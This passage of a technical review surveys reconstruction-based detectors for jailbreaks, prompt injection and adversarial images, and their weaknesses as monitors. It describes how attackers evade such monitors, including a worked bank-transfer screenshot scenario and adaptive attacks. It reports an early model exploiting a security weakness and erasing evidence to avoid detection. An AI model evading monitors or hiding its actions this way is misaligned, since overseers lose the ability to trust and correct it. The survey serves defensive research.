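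A check with an accuracy of about 0.9 can also raise many false alarms. On BLIP-2, a version with five fixed encoders caught 89.1% of attacks of one type and flagged 11.1% of clean images. If one image in 1,000 were attacked, the check would raise about 111 false alarms for each attacked image. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more attacks, because the scores of clean and attacked images overlap widely. With one encoder, similarities ranged from 0.15 to 0.94 for clean photographs and from 0.05 to 0.83 for attacked ones.

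The whole check took about 15 seconds per image on a single workstation graphics card. Captioning took 0.2 seconds, drawing 5 and comparing 10. The revised version reports that cutting the drawing from 50 steps to 10 reduced the total to 1.2 seconds, with a small loss of detection performance. That total probably leaves out the comparison, which fewer drawing steps would not speed up. The captioning time plus one fifth of the drawing time is exactly 1.2 seconds.

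In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), Liang, Xu and colleagues independently timed MirrorCheck at 2.0 to 3.1 seconds per input on a data-centre processor. CIDER took 0.8 to 1.4 seconds and JailGuard took 15 to 21.

### Random encoders and one-time noise

Fares and colleagues propose two protections against an attacker who targets the encoder. The defender can average the similarities from several encoders, so that fooling one of them is not enough. The defender can also create what they call a "one-time-use" encoder by adding a little random noise to an encoder's parameters before each use. An attack fitted precisely to the original parameters may then fail. The noise has to be small, or the encoder can no longer judge similarity.

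The revised version adds random selection. For each image, the check picks between one and ten encoders and one generator from a collection that includes Stable Diffusion, UniDiffuser and ControlNet. Against attacks not designed to evade the check, the benefit of adding encoders levelled off at five to seven.

This resembles MagNet's random choice of autoencoder, which Carlini and Wagner defeated. MirrorCheck's encoders differ more in architecture than MagNet's autoencoders did, but most of those tested were versions of CLIP or of its open reproduction, OpenCLIP. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) found that a single perturbation can fool many different CLIP encoders, and vision-language models built on them, across many images. Using several CLIP encoders therefore doesn't provide several independent checks. Encoders from other families, trained on different data for different tasks, would probably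 add more protection than more versions of CLIP.

### Ten images and an informed attacker

The 2024 version assumed a black-box attacker, but the revised version includes a white-box test in which the attacker knew the protected model, the generator and all ten encoders in the collection. The attacker tried to make an image that would produce a chosen false caption and still have a high similarity to the redrawn picture, whichever encoders and noise the check used. Each pixel could again change by at most 8/255.

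Detection accuracy was close to 95% with three encoders and low or medium noise. With seven or more encoders, it was above 98% at every noise level. At the highest noise level, it rose from 71% with one encoder to 99% with ten. When the check uses all ten encoders, it no longer chooses them at random, so keeping the choice secret can't explain the best result. If that result is sound, the reason is that ten encoders are hard to fool together, and the noise makes it harder.

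But the test used only ten pairs of an image and a target caption, with 100 optimisation steps for each. Even if the check caught all ten attacks, its true miss rate could be as high as 26%, because a check with that miss rate would still catch ten in a row about 5% of the time. Averaging over three random seeds does not help much when the images stay the same. It is also unclear from the description of the test what the percentages count. Ten attacked images judged three times cannot give 98% or 99%, so the average must include clean images or repeated random draws.

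A test this small can rule out that its attack succeeds nearly every time, as Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet did, but it can't distinguish a miss rate of 2% from one of 20%. It also can't show how well a better attack would do. The attack combined its two goals in a weighted sum, an approach that had made four other detectors look more robust than they were. It also had to approximate the captioning step with a trained substitute, because gradients can't pass through words. If the substitute was inaccurate, the attack may have failed for the same reason early attacks on DiffPure did.

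A second white-box test, with a different objective, gave much weaker results. The check used a fixed set of CLIP encoders, and the attacker knew all of them.

| Encoders in the check | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with one-time noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

With three encoders, accuracy was 65% to 75%, compared with about 95% in the main white-box test. Accuracy improved when the defender added encoders or hid some of them from the attacker. When the attacker did not know two of the five encoders and used substitutes, accuracy without noise was 85%. All the published figures are multiples of 0.05, which would happen if each came from 20 images, so small differences between them mean little. Still, a defender has no good reason to plan on the 98% accuracy figure rather than the 75% one.

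The paper does not report how many attacked images still produced the false caption in either test. An attack that fails to change the caption does no harm, but flagging it still counts as a detection. For the second test, the revised version compares the model's captions with the ones the attacker wanted. Their average similarity was 0.60 to 0.67, down from 0.73 for the attack that ignored the check. Evading MirrorCheck therefore made the attack less effective, but these averages do not show how many images both fooled the model and passed the check, so the undetected rate cannot be calculated.

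The case for the check's robustness is partly theoretical. The attacker wants a caption that is far from the image in meaning, but the image must also be close in meaning to a drawing of that caption. The developers argue that an attacker can rarely achieve both. This would be true if the encoders' similarity scores matched human judgment, but the two requirements are compatible for an attacker who can fool the encoders, as the results for ViT-B/32 on UniDiffuser illustrate.

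No independent group appears to have repeated either white-box test. Liang and colleagues did run MirrorCheck themselves, but on attacks with another purpose.

### Attacks that leave the caption alone

These attacks were jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Two of the five used optimised perturbations, and the other three manipulated the prompt or picture more openly. Liang and colleagues compared 400 safe inputs with attacked versions of harmful ones. MirrorCheck's average AUROC was 0.55 on LLaVA, 0.49 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.58 on CogVLM, little better than guessing. It reached 0.93 against one of the perturbation attacks on LLaVA, but only 0.36 against the same kind of attack on Qwen2.5-VL.

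A jailbreak can make the model comply with a harmful request even when the model captions the picture correctly. The redrawn picture then matches the original, so the check does not detect the attack. The low scores are therefore consistent with the earlier results, which concerned attacks on the caption.

CIDER was designed for jailbreaks. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, start from the observation that a perturbation optimised for this purpose moves the image closer in meaning to harmful requests. Removing noise weakens that effect. CIDER therefore computes

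*⟨E_text, E_original⟩ − ⟨E_text, E_denoised⟩*,

where the *E*s are the vectors for the user's text, the original image and the denoised image, and the brackets stand for cosine similarity. It flags the image if the similarity drops by more than a threshold, which Xu and colleagues set so that 95% of clean images would pass.

CIDER caught about 80% of 800 attacked pairs of image and request. JailGuard caught between 32% and 94%, depending on the protected model, because it relies on the model's tendency to refuse. It did best with GPT-4V, which was already well trained to refuse harmful requests. But the 800 pairs combined 160 requests with what must have been only five attacked images, so they are weak evidence of how well CIDER works against a variety of perturbations.

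In tests by Liang and colleagues, CIDER's average AUROC ranged from 0.42 to 0.62 and JailGuard's from 0.53 to 0.74. At a 1% false positive rate, most of the existing detectors they compared caught almost nothing. Liang and colleagues were promoting a competing detector, but *MMJ-Bench* (2024) also rated JailGuard the least effective of the defences it compared, and found that both JailGuard and CIDER made the protected models less useful for ordinary tasks.

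None of the three detectors did well across different kinds of attack. Each looks for one consequence of tampering, such as a false caption, a drop in similarity after denoising, or unstable answers. An attack that doesn't have that consequence goes undetected, even if the attacker doesn't know about the detector.

### A screenshot shown to a monitor

Suppose an agent is about to confirm a bank transfer and a monitor receives a screenshot of the page. The page's owner wants the monitor to allow the transfer.

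The owner could add a faint perturbation that makes the monitor caption the page as a weather forecast. MirrorCheck is well suited to detecting this attack. The generator draws a weather forecast from the caption. Unless the perturbation also fools the encoders, they give the drawing a low similarity score against the screenshot of the payment form, and the check flags the screenshot.

The owner could instead use a visible notice on the page to tell automated reviewers that the bank has already approved the transfer. An accurate caption describes a payment form with an approval notice, so the generator draws such a form, the pictures match, and the screenshot passes. The monitor has read the page correctly, but the attack succeeds if the monitor treats the notice as true. Xu and colleagues exclude visible text from CIDER's task for a similar reason and suggest text recognition as the better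 tool.

A third option is to change something too small for the caption to mention, such as one digit of the account number or a line of grey print under the button. The caption is "a payment form on a banking website" with or without the change. The generator fills in arbitrary digits and small print, and the encoders, which compare overall content, give both versions nearly the same score. A longer caption could include the account number, but the generator would have to draw it legibly and the encoders would have to detect a single wrong digit, so it would be easier to compare the page's text directly.

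Screenshots also make false alarms more likely. A page can contain hundreds of words, and a caption includes only a few, so the redrawn picture of a harmless page may look quite different from the original. The defender would have to lower the similarity threshold to let such pages pass, which would also let more attacks through. MirrorCheck's published tests used mostly photographs, so they do not show how large this effect would be.

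MirrorCheck is also hard to apply to a monitor because a monitor outputs a verdict, such as "harmless", and a generator cannot redraw the image from that. The defender has to request a caption separately and assume that an attack on the verdict would also distort the caption. The jailbreak results are a reason to doubt that assumption, since those attacks changed how a model responded to an image without having to change how it would describe it. A defender could reduce the risk by making the monitor reach its verdict from the caption alone, but the monitor would then miss any danger the caption leaves out.

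## Text prompts: rewriting and comparing

Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so it can't be changed faintly throughout as an image's pixels can, and anyone who reads it can see when one token replaces another. But attackers of language models seldom need to hide their changes, because people don't check most of the text these models process. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) therefore let attackers add text of any length but limited them to 513,000 runs of a model. They estimated that such attacks require 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images.

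Three methods for text resemble a reconstruction check. A perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability. In paraphrasing, a defender rewords the text and checks whether the protected model's answer changes. In back-translation, the defender infers the request from the model's answer and judges the inferred request. Researchers have tested these methods mainly for protecting the answering model, rather than a monitor, against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

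### Two strings and their perplexity

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The perplexity of a text *x* with *n* tokens is

*PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))*.

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The filter relies on likelihood alone and makes no copy of the text, like some of the image detectors described earlier.

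Suppose a document begins "These are the minutes of the last meeting", and someone adds eight more words. The table gives illustrative scores, with each word counted as one token.

| Added words | Perplexity of the added words | Perplexity of the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 |
| "lantern seven of Tuesday copper verb beneath spoon" | 20,000 | 632 |
| "The chairman has already approved them for publication" | 30 | 24 |

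Both halves of the text have eight words, so the perplexity of the whole is the square root of the product of the halves' perplexities, for example √(20 × 20,000) ≈ 632. A filter with a threshold of 200 flags the random words and passes the sentence about the chairman. It passes that sentence whether or not the chairman approved anything, and a version with "has not yet approved them" would score about the same.

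Real scores also don't track meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) used GPT-2, an early language model, to measure the perplexity of three film reviews. "This film is good" scored 137, "This film is bad" scored 237, and the misspelt "This film is goodd" scored 1,045.

A long document can also hide a short string. If 800 ordinary words came before the eight random ones, the perplexity of the whole text would be only about 21. Jain and colleagues therefore also tried a windowed filter, which scores the text in chunks of ten tokens and flags the text if any chunk's perplexity exceeds the threshold.

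### What the filters caught

The attack that prompted this work searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. These strings usually look like gibberish. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated about 1,400 prompts containing such strings, and nearly 90% of the prompts had a perplexity above 1,000 under GPT-2.

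However, some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, including short phrases, code, mathematics and text in languages other than English. Most were short, whereas the attacks were long, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks in the test set but missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks. Its overall score implies almost no false alarms among some 26,000 ordinary prompts, although those prompts came from the same seven collections as the training data.

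Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity of any harmful request without an added string. At that threshold, the filter caught nearly every attack on five models. It also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions on average, ranging from 2.7% to 11.1% depending on the model. The windowed version flagged 8.9% on average. The researchers considered it untenable to drop that many requests and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) still called perplexity filters appealing for their low false positive rate, which seems inconsistent with these measurements.

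In 2023, attackers who also tried to keep perplexity low usually failed to jailbreak the model. Jain and colleagues took this as a sign that text might be easier to defend than images, but warned that better search methods could change that.

Attackers can also avoid detection by writing fluently. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested a windowed filter on emails with hidden instructions for Gemini 1.5. At a false positive rate of 1%, the filter caught 69% to 75% of the injections made of random tokens and none of those in natural language. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) collected 100 fluent jailbreaks from public sources, and a perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 test records. Those records reuse the same prompts many times, so they are weaker evidence than 3,000 distinct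 prompts would be.

Manipulated text can look more normal than clean text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested whether perplexity could detect documents written by language models to sabotage systems that answer questions from retrieved texts. The AUROC was 0.55 on one collection and 0.76 on another, but only 0.20 on financial texts, because the manipulated documents there had an average perplexity of 11.4 and the clean ones 20.1. This resembles the result in which house numbers outranked photographs. Language models assign low perplexity to text written by language models, much as an autoencoder could easily copy SHIFT's generated images.

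Perplexity is more promising where normal text varies little. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) uses it to find traces of intrusions in system logs. The model that computes it is trained on normal logs and also sees earlier entries as context. A similar filter might help a monitor that reads an agent's commands, if the agent's normal work is equally repetitive.

### Restating the text

Jain and colleagues describe paraphrasing as the natural counterpart, for text, of defences that encode and decode an image. A second language model restates the prompt, ideally keeping ordinary instructions and losing the adversarial string, and the protected model receives only the paraphrase.

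Paraphrasing cut the attack's success rate on the model Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for harmful requests without an added string. On Guanaco, the rate fell from 96% to 33%, compared with 31% without the string. Paraphrasing helped little on Alpaca, which complied with 95% of harmful requests even without the string. Performance on ordinary instructions dropped by about 10% to 15%. In a small test, an attacker who knew the paraphrasing model's parameters could make it reproduce an adversarial string exactly.

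Shi and colleagues found that paraphrasing the email cut the success rates of three attacks on Gemini 1.5 from between 82% and 99% to between 0% and 40%, without making the summaries of harmless emails worse. Paraphrasing was less effective on Gemini 2.0, where the random-token attack still succeeded 18% of the time and the two natural-language attacks 53% and 77% of the time. Without a defence, all three succeeded at least 97% of the time. The two tests used different tasks, so the newer model may not be the only reason for the weaker results. None of these attacks was designed with paraphrasing in mind.

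In all these tests, paraphrasing worked like MagNet's reformer, changing the input without flagging attacks. To use paraphrasing to check a monitor, the defender would compare the monitor's scores for the original and the paraphrase, as some of MagNet's detectors compared a classifier's outputs for an input and its reconstruction. If an attack depends on exact wording, the two scores should differ.

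Such a check would have to account for monitors that change their verdicts when only the wording changes. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) studied guard models, which judge whether a chatbot's answer is safe. They paraphrased each answer several times and counted how often at least one paraphrase reversed the verdict.

| Guard model's original verdict | Answers with at least one reversal, across six models |
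|---|---|
| Confidently safe | 0.06–0.8% |
| Ambiguous | 24–83% |
| Confidently unsafe | 36–75% |

The top row is the most relevant because an attacker wants a harmful text to look safe. If paraphrasing almost never changes the verdict on clean texts that the monitor confidently calls safe, a reversal is a useful warning. But how often the verdict changes depends on the style of the paraphrase. When Pinneri and Louizos used styles such as legalese and pirate talk, the rate rose to 6% for one guard model and 19% for another. Ambiguous texts would cause many false alarms in any style. The high rates for unsafe answers are less certain, since round values such as 50%, 60% and 75% probably come from only a few answers.

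No published study appears to have tested a rewriting check on a monitor's input. The closest work uses paraphrasing to undo manipulation. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) paraphrased manipulated text before a language model classified it as, for example, toxic or spam, and measured how often the classification was correct. It did not treat a changed classification as a sign of manipulation. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, includes a defence that paraphrases what an agent reads, alongside guard models that block suspicious text.

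### Guessing the request from the answer

A paraphrase starts from text that the attacker wrote. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, start from the protected model's answer, which the attacker controls only indirectly:

1. The protected model answers the prompt. If it refuses, the procedure ends.
2. Another language model reads only the answer and guesses the request behind it, choosing the most harmful guess if several fit.
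3. The protected model receives the guessed request. If it refuses that, the system also refuses the original prompt.

A role-play story may disguise a request for a plan to rob a charity, but the answer is still such a plan. The request guessed from that answer lacks the disguise, so the model refuses it. MirrorCheck works similarly, but uses a caption instead of an answer.

A poor guess could lead the system to refuse a harmless prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore compute the average log-probability of the answer's first tokens given the guessed request, and ignore the guess if the average is below −2 (a perplexity above *e*² ≈ 7.4). This safeguard is also a kind of reconstruction check, because it tests how well the guess accounts for the answer.

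The table shows how often the defences stopped attacks on Vicuna, using 50 harmful requests.

| Attack | No defence | Paraphrase | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-looking string | 8% | 84% | 98% |
| Prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm | 4% | 30% | 96% |
| Prompts refined by a language model, unaware of the defence | 8% | 80% | 94% |
| Prompts refined by a language model, aware of the defence | 8% | 4% | 56% |

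The last row matters most for security, and back-translation did far better there than paraphrasing. But the standard for success was lenient. A language model rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 10, and any rating below 10 counted as a successful defence.

Wang and colleagues measured the quality of answers to 80 harmless prompts but did not report a false positive rate. On Vicuna, quality fell from 6.80 to 6.34 out of 10, and to 6.11 without the safeguard against poor guesses. On GPT-3.5, it fell from 8.71 to 8.60. The average time for a harmless prompt rose from 42 to 87 seconds, but stopping the second answer after 20 tokens reduced this to 50 seconds.

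The method needs a model that refuses plainly worded harmful requests, and Wang and colleagues expect it to work less well on answers in cipher. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) still uses it as a baseline, to represent defences that reconstruct intent. Some later methods infer the intent directly from the prompt and make no comparison. *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (2025) has a model work out the user's actual question and judge that question, whatever the framing. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) trains the protected model to state the intent before it answers.

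### Rebuilding a request from an outline

*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest text version of the original check. One language model turns the request into a structured outline, another rebuilds the request from the outline alone, and a third looks for information that was lost or distorted in the process. The outline corresponds to an autoencoder's short code.

Yin and colleagues expect jailbreaks to lose information when reduced to an outline, because many scatter a harmful request across code, lists or symbols, which the outline may not fully capture. They also prove that if two requests differ in some important respect but have the same outline, no method that sees only the outline can restore both correctly. At least one rebuilt request will then fail to match its original.

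The method is weak against coherent attacks, because a coherent request fits into an outline and is reconstructed intact. *DoubtProbe* therefore adds a second branch that judges the original prompt directly. Together, the branches cut the success rate of attacks hidden in code-like structures from 15.2% to 0.1%. On JBB, a more varied collection of jailbreaks, the rate fell from 29.3% to 10.0%, so about a third of the previously successful attacks still worked. The system flagged 2.2% of harmless requests in one collection and 1.6% in another.

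Yin and colleagues also describe the system as stable under adaptive attacks by someone who can only submit prompts and see the final result. The combined figures do not show how much the reconstruction contributes, because an ordinary judge also reads every prompt.

### Deception in ordinary language

A good paraphrase keeps the meaning of the text, including any false claims, and better rewriting models keep it more closely. For example, the false claim "The chairman has already approved them for publication" might become "The chair has already cleared them for release". A monitor that accepted the claim in the original will probably accept it in the paraphrase, so its two verdicts will agree. Rebuilding the text from an outline has the same problem, because the outline would list the approval as a fact and the rebuilt text would repeat it.

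This attacker is like the one in the three-dimensional example who stays in the plane. Lies, false authority and misleading context are all common in normal text, so a deceptive sentence need not score as unusual under a model of normal text. Pratap and colleagues make a similar point about fluent jailbreaks, which contain no short passage that a defender could delete to make them harmless.

Large evaluations of prompt defences in general have found similar results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences. Attackers who don't adapt to the defence do much worse. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that current moderation filters can often block jailbreaks not designed to evade them.

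Defenders can reply that a deceptive text still has to produce an answer or action, which may reveal the deception even if the wording does not. The back-translation results support this, since fluent prompts that survived paraphrasing often led to answers that revealed the attack. Shi and colleagues provide stronger evidence from agents. They gave a separate model the user's request and the agent's proposed action, but not the email the agent had read, and asked whether the action was plausible. With this defence, at most 0.4% of ordinary attacks on Gemini 2.0 succeeded, and at most 3% of attacks designed to defeat it. It was the strongest of the eight defences they tested, though they did not measure its false alarms.

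That defence compares what the agent does with what the user wanted, without reconstructing the email, so it works only when the two differ. If the user asked for a summary of the minutes and the agent is about to publish them, the mismatch is obvious. But if the user asked the agent to publish the minutes once the chairman had approved them, a false claim of approval makes publishing appear to match the request. To discover that the claim is false, the monitor has to check with the chairman or look at a record that the attacker could not change.

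## Language-model activations: compressing and restoring internal states

Paraphrasing a text leaves its false claims intact, but a monitor can also read the activations of the model that processes the text. A language model computes one activation for each token after every layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, each activation is a list of 3,584 numbers. Later layers work from these lists, so the lists together must contain whatever information the model uses to choose its next words, including conclusions it never writes down.

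Researchers have compressed and restored activations with small autoencoders trained on harmless inputs, with sparse autoencoders, and with autoencoders that encode activations as English text.

### An autoencoder for safety scores

In *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a reconstruction check to detect jailbreaks. This is the detector they were promoting when they tested MirrorCheck and CIDER.

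At each layer, a linear probe uses the activation of the last input token to estimate the probability that the input is unsafe. The detector keeps the layers where the probe is at least 90% accurate on validation data, which turns each input into a list of roughly 30 probabilities. An autoencoder with a three-layer encoder and a matching decoder compresses and restores this list, rather than the activations themselves. The detector flags the input if the squared error is above a threshold.

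Liang and colleagues trained the probes on 100 pairs of harmless and plainly harmful requests, and the autoencoder on 320 harmless inputs. Neither training set included jailbreaks, but the probes need examples of harmful requests, so normal data alone is not enough to train the method.

The tests used three vision-language models and six jailbreaks of the same two kinds as in the MirrorCheck tests. One of the jailbreaks, MML, turns the request into a puzzle that involves both text and a picture.

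| Protected model | Average AUROC | AUROC on MML | Attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate, average | MML attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.98 | 0.96 | 49% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.98 | 0.93 | 76% | 0% |
| CogVLM | 0.97 | 0.88 | 72% | 0% |

The detection rate was zero despite an AUROC of 0.96 because a few harmless inputs had higher errors than every MML attack. One harmless prompt with a higher error than an MML attack was a request for code to reproduce a figure. The test used at most 400 harmless inputs, so a false positive rate of 1% allows at most four false positives, and a few unusual prompts can determine the detection rate.

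Liang and colleagues set their own threshold at the 90th percentile of harmless inputs, so their detector flags about one harmless input in ten, nearly as many as MirrorCheck flagged on BLIP-2. At this threshold, it caught nearly all the attacks, including most of the MML ones.

The detector's average errors were higher for attacks than for harmless inputs, even unfamiliar ones. Harmless questions about art, computer science and mathematics, which were unlike its training data, had average errors between 0.03 and 0.13. The harmless test inputs averaged 0.08 to 0.10, and the attacks 0.22 to 0.90. The image autoencoders handled unfamiliar inputs less well. The probes are a likely reason for the difference, since they discard most of what makes an input unfamiliar before the autoencoder processes it.

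Removing parts of the system also suggests that its performance comes largely from the probes. Performance fell most when Liang and colleagues gave the autoencoder raw activations instead of the probes' outputs. When they kept the probes and replaced the autoencoder with a simple rule, the average AUROC was still 0.86 to 0.88. The rule flagged an input if any layer's probability exceeded that layer's limit, which was set so that 5% of harmless inputs exceed it. With about 30 layers, a harmless input has many chances to be flagged, so the rule is a weak baseline. Averaging the probabilities might have come closer to the autoencoder's performance.

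Harmless inputs mostly get low probabilities from the probes at every layer, so an autoencoder trained on them may return low probabilities whatever it receives. Its error would then mainly measure how strongly the probes respond, and the autoencoder would combine 30 probes into one score.

None of the six attacks targeted the detector. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attacks designed to manipulate the internal representations, so the figures apply only to attackers who do not try to defeat the check.

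### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder has a code that is larger than its input, but only a few entries of the code may be active at once. For an activation *a*, a common design computes

*z = ReLU(W_E a + b_E)* and *â = W_D z + b_D*,

where *z* is the code and *â* the restored activation. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the code, which pushes most entries to zero. Some designs skip the penalty and keep only the *k* largest entries. Researchers call the entries features, because many of them respond to one recognisable thing, such as a breed of dog. A person or a model works out what each feature stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

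In 2026, two research groups used sparse autoencoders to detect out-of-distribution images without using the reconstruction error. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) train one autoencoder for each of several layers of an image classifier, then discard the decoders. They use cosine similarity to compare the features active in a new image with the average for the class the classifier predicts, and average the result over the layers.

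Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, say explicitly that they do not use the autoencoder for its reconstruction loss. Theirs turns 768 numbers into 7,680 features, of which at most 128 may be active. They found that an unfamiliar image tends to activate the main features of the class it is mistaken for, but more weakly and evenly than a real member of that class. Their score is therefore

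*KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)*,

where *Pᵢ* is feature *i*'s share of the activity among the class's main features, and *Qᵢ* is its usual share. Suppose a class has three main features with usual shares of 70%, 20% and 10%. An image with shares of 68%, 22% and 10% scores 0.001, and one with 40%, 30% and 30% scores 0.23. The autoencoder might restore both equally well.

On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, Karmacharya and colleagues' detector had an average AUROC of 0.92 and Oh and colleagues' had 0.87, though they were tested on different sets of unfamiliar images. At a false positive rate of 5%, meaning that 95% of familiar images pass, the detectors missed an average of 26% and 41% of unfamiliar images, respectively. They missed 84% and 82% on SSB-Hard, a set of images close in meaning to the familiar ones. Nobody had tampered with the unfamiliar images, so these results provide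 little evidence about how well the detectors would catch attacks.

There is some evidence that reconstruction error can help identify unfamiliar inputs to language models. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that the error and the number of spurious features both rose as inputs became more unfamiliar, and combined the two into one "energy" score. Its experiments included nearly 10,000 jailbreak prompts given to Llama 3.1 8B.

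*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder for each of six language models on about 206,000 activations from safe inputs. It reports that the squared error grows with the square of the activations' size, while the sparsity penalty grows only in proportion to it. A model with larger activations therefore needs a heavier penalty to get equally sparse codes. A threshold on the raw error also would not carry over from one model to another.

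### Turning activations into English

In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the code is a passage of English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues build an NLA from two copies of the language model they are studying. The "verbalizer" receives an activation *h* and writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens. The "reconstructor" reads only the description and produces an activation *AR(z)*. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts NLAs with sparse autoencoders, whose features are named only after training.

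The reward for the verbalizer is

*r(h, z) = −‖h − AR(z)‖²*,

so a description is good if the reconstructor can recover the activation from it. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression at the same time. Nothing in the reward requires the description to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both parts on summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model, and penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving.

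They measure quality as the fraction of variance explained,

*FVE = 1 − E‖h − AR(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²*,

where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The summaries alone gave 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of the variance, so a typical reconstruction is √0.3 ≈ 0.55 times as far from the original as the average activation is. This is accurate enough to recover the gist of an activation, but it leaves a large error on every clean input.

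Anthropic uses NLAs to audit models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions kept mentioning the language long before the model used it, which led the auditors to training examples in which only the questions had been translated. NLAs also reveal signs that a model represents a situation as a test without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs on 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

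In a more controlled test, an AI agent investigated a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Without access to the training data, the agent found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA, and in fewer than 3% with other tools. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes a later case in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview exploited a security weakness and then removed the evidence. The descriptions of its activations called the clean-up an attempt to avoid detection.

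### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

The descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA produced a description that mentioned a chronicle not named in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions were more often correct about general themes than about specific details, and that false statements were usually related to the text. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

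They also tested whether the reconstructor could help tell true statements from false ones. If a statement does not reflect the activation, deleting it should hardly affect the reconstruction. On average, deleting true statements worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but results for individual texts were so noisy that the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single statement.

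In their experiments, the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) retrained NLAs for three open models and found that the descriptions scored higher on an index of unsupported claims as reconstruction improved, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Both quantities changed over the course of training, so the correlations do not prove that one caused the other.

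*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee truthful descriptions. Suppose the verbalizer swapped the words "approved" and "rejected" in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. The reconstructed activations would be unchanged, and so would their scores, but a person reading the description would learn the opposite of what it used to say.

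The proof shows what is possible, but training may not produce it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a private code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected the reconstruction. Denamganaï tested for one by giving the descriptions to another model's reconstructor. It did no worse than the original reconstructor for Qwen2.5-7B but somewhat worse for Gemma-3-12B, which suggests that the Gemma NLA had developed some conventions of its own.

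Ordinary omissions and errors seem to be the larger problem. Denamganaï wrote short, true accounts of 96 conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma, then created up to eight false versions of each by changing one or two details. A language model had to pick the true account using only the NLA's description. On a scale where 0% means the description was no more useful than one from another conversation and 100% means the model always chose correctly, the model scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. When given the conversation itself, it scored 92% to 100%. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from.

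A description of one activation cannot be expected to contain every detail of a conversation, and Anthropic's NLAs for its larger models may do better. But a monitor often depends on details such as whether somebody approved or refused a payment.

Denamganaï also cites an experiment that began an NLA's training on deliberately false summaries. This NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal one, but a judge rated only 0.7% of its statements plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. Both percentages are very low, partly because the model was small and the training data limited. Still, a user could hardly tell from the reconstruction scores that one NLA was much less truthful than the other.

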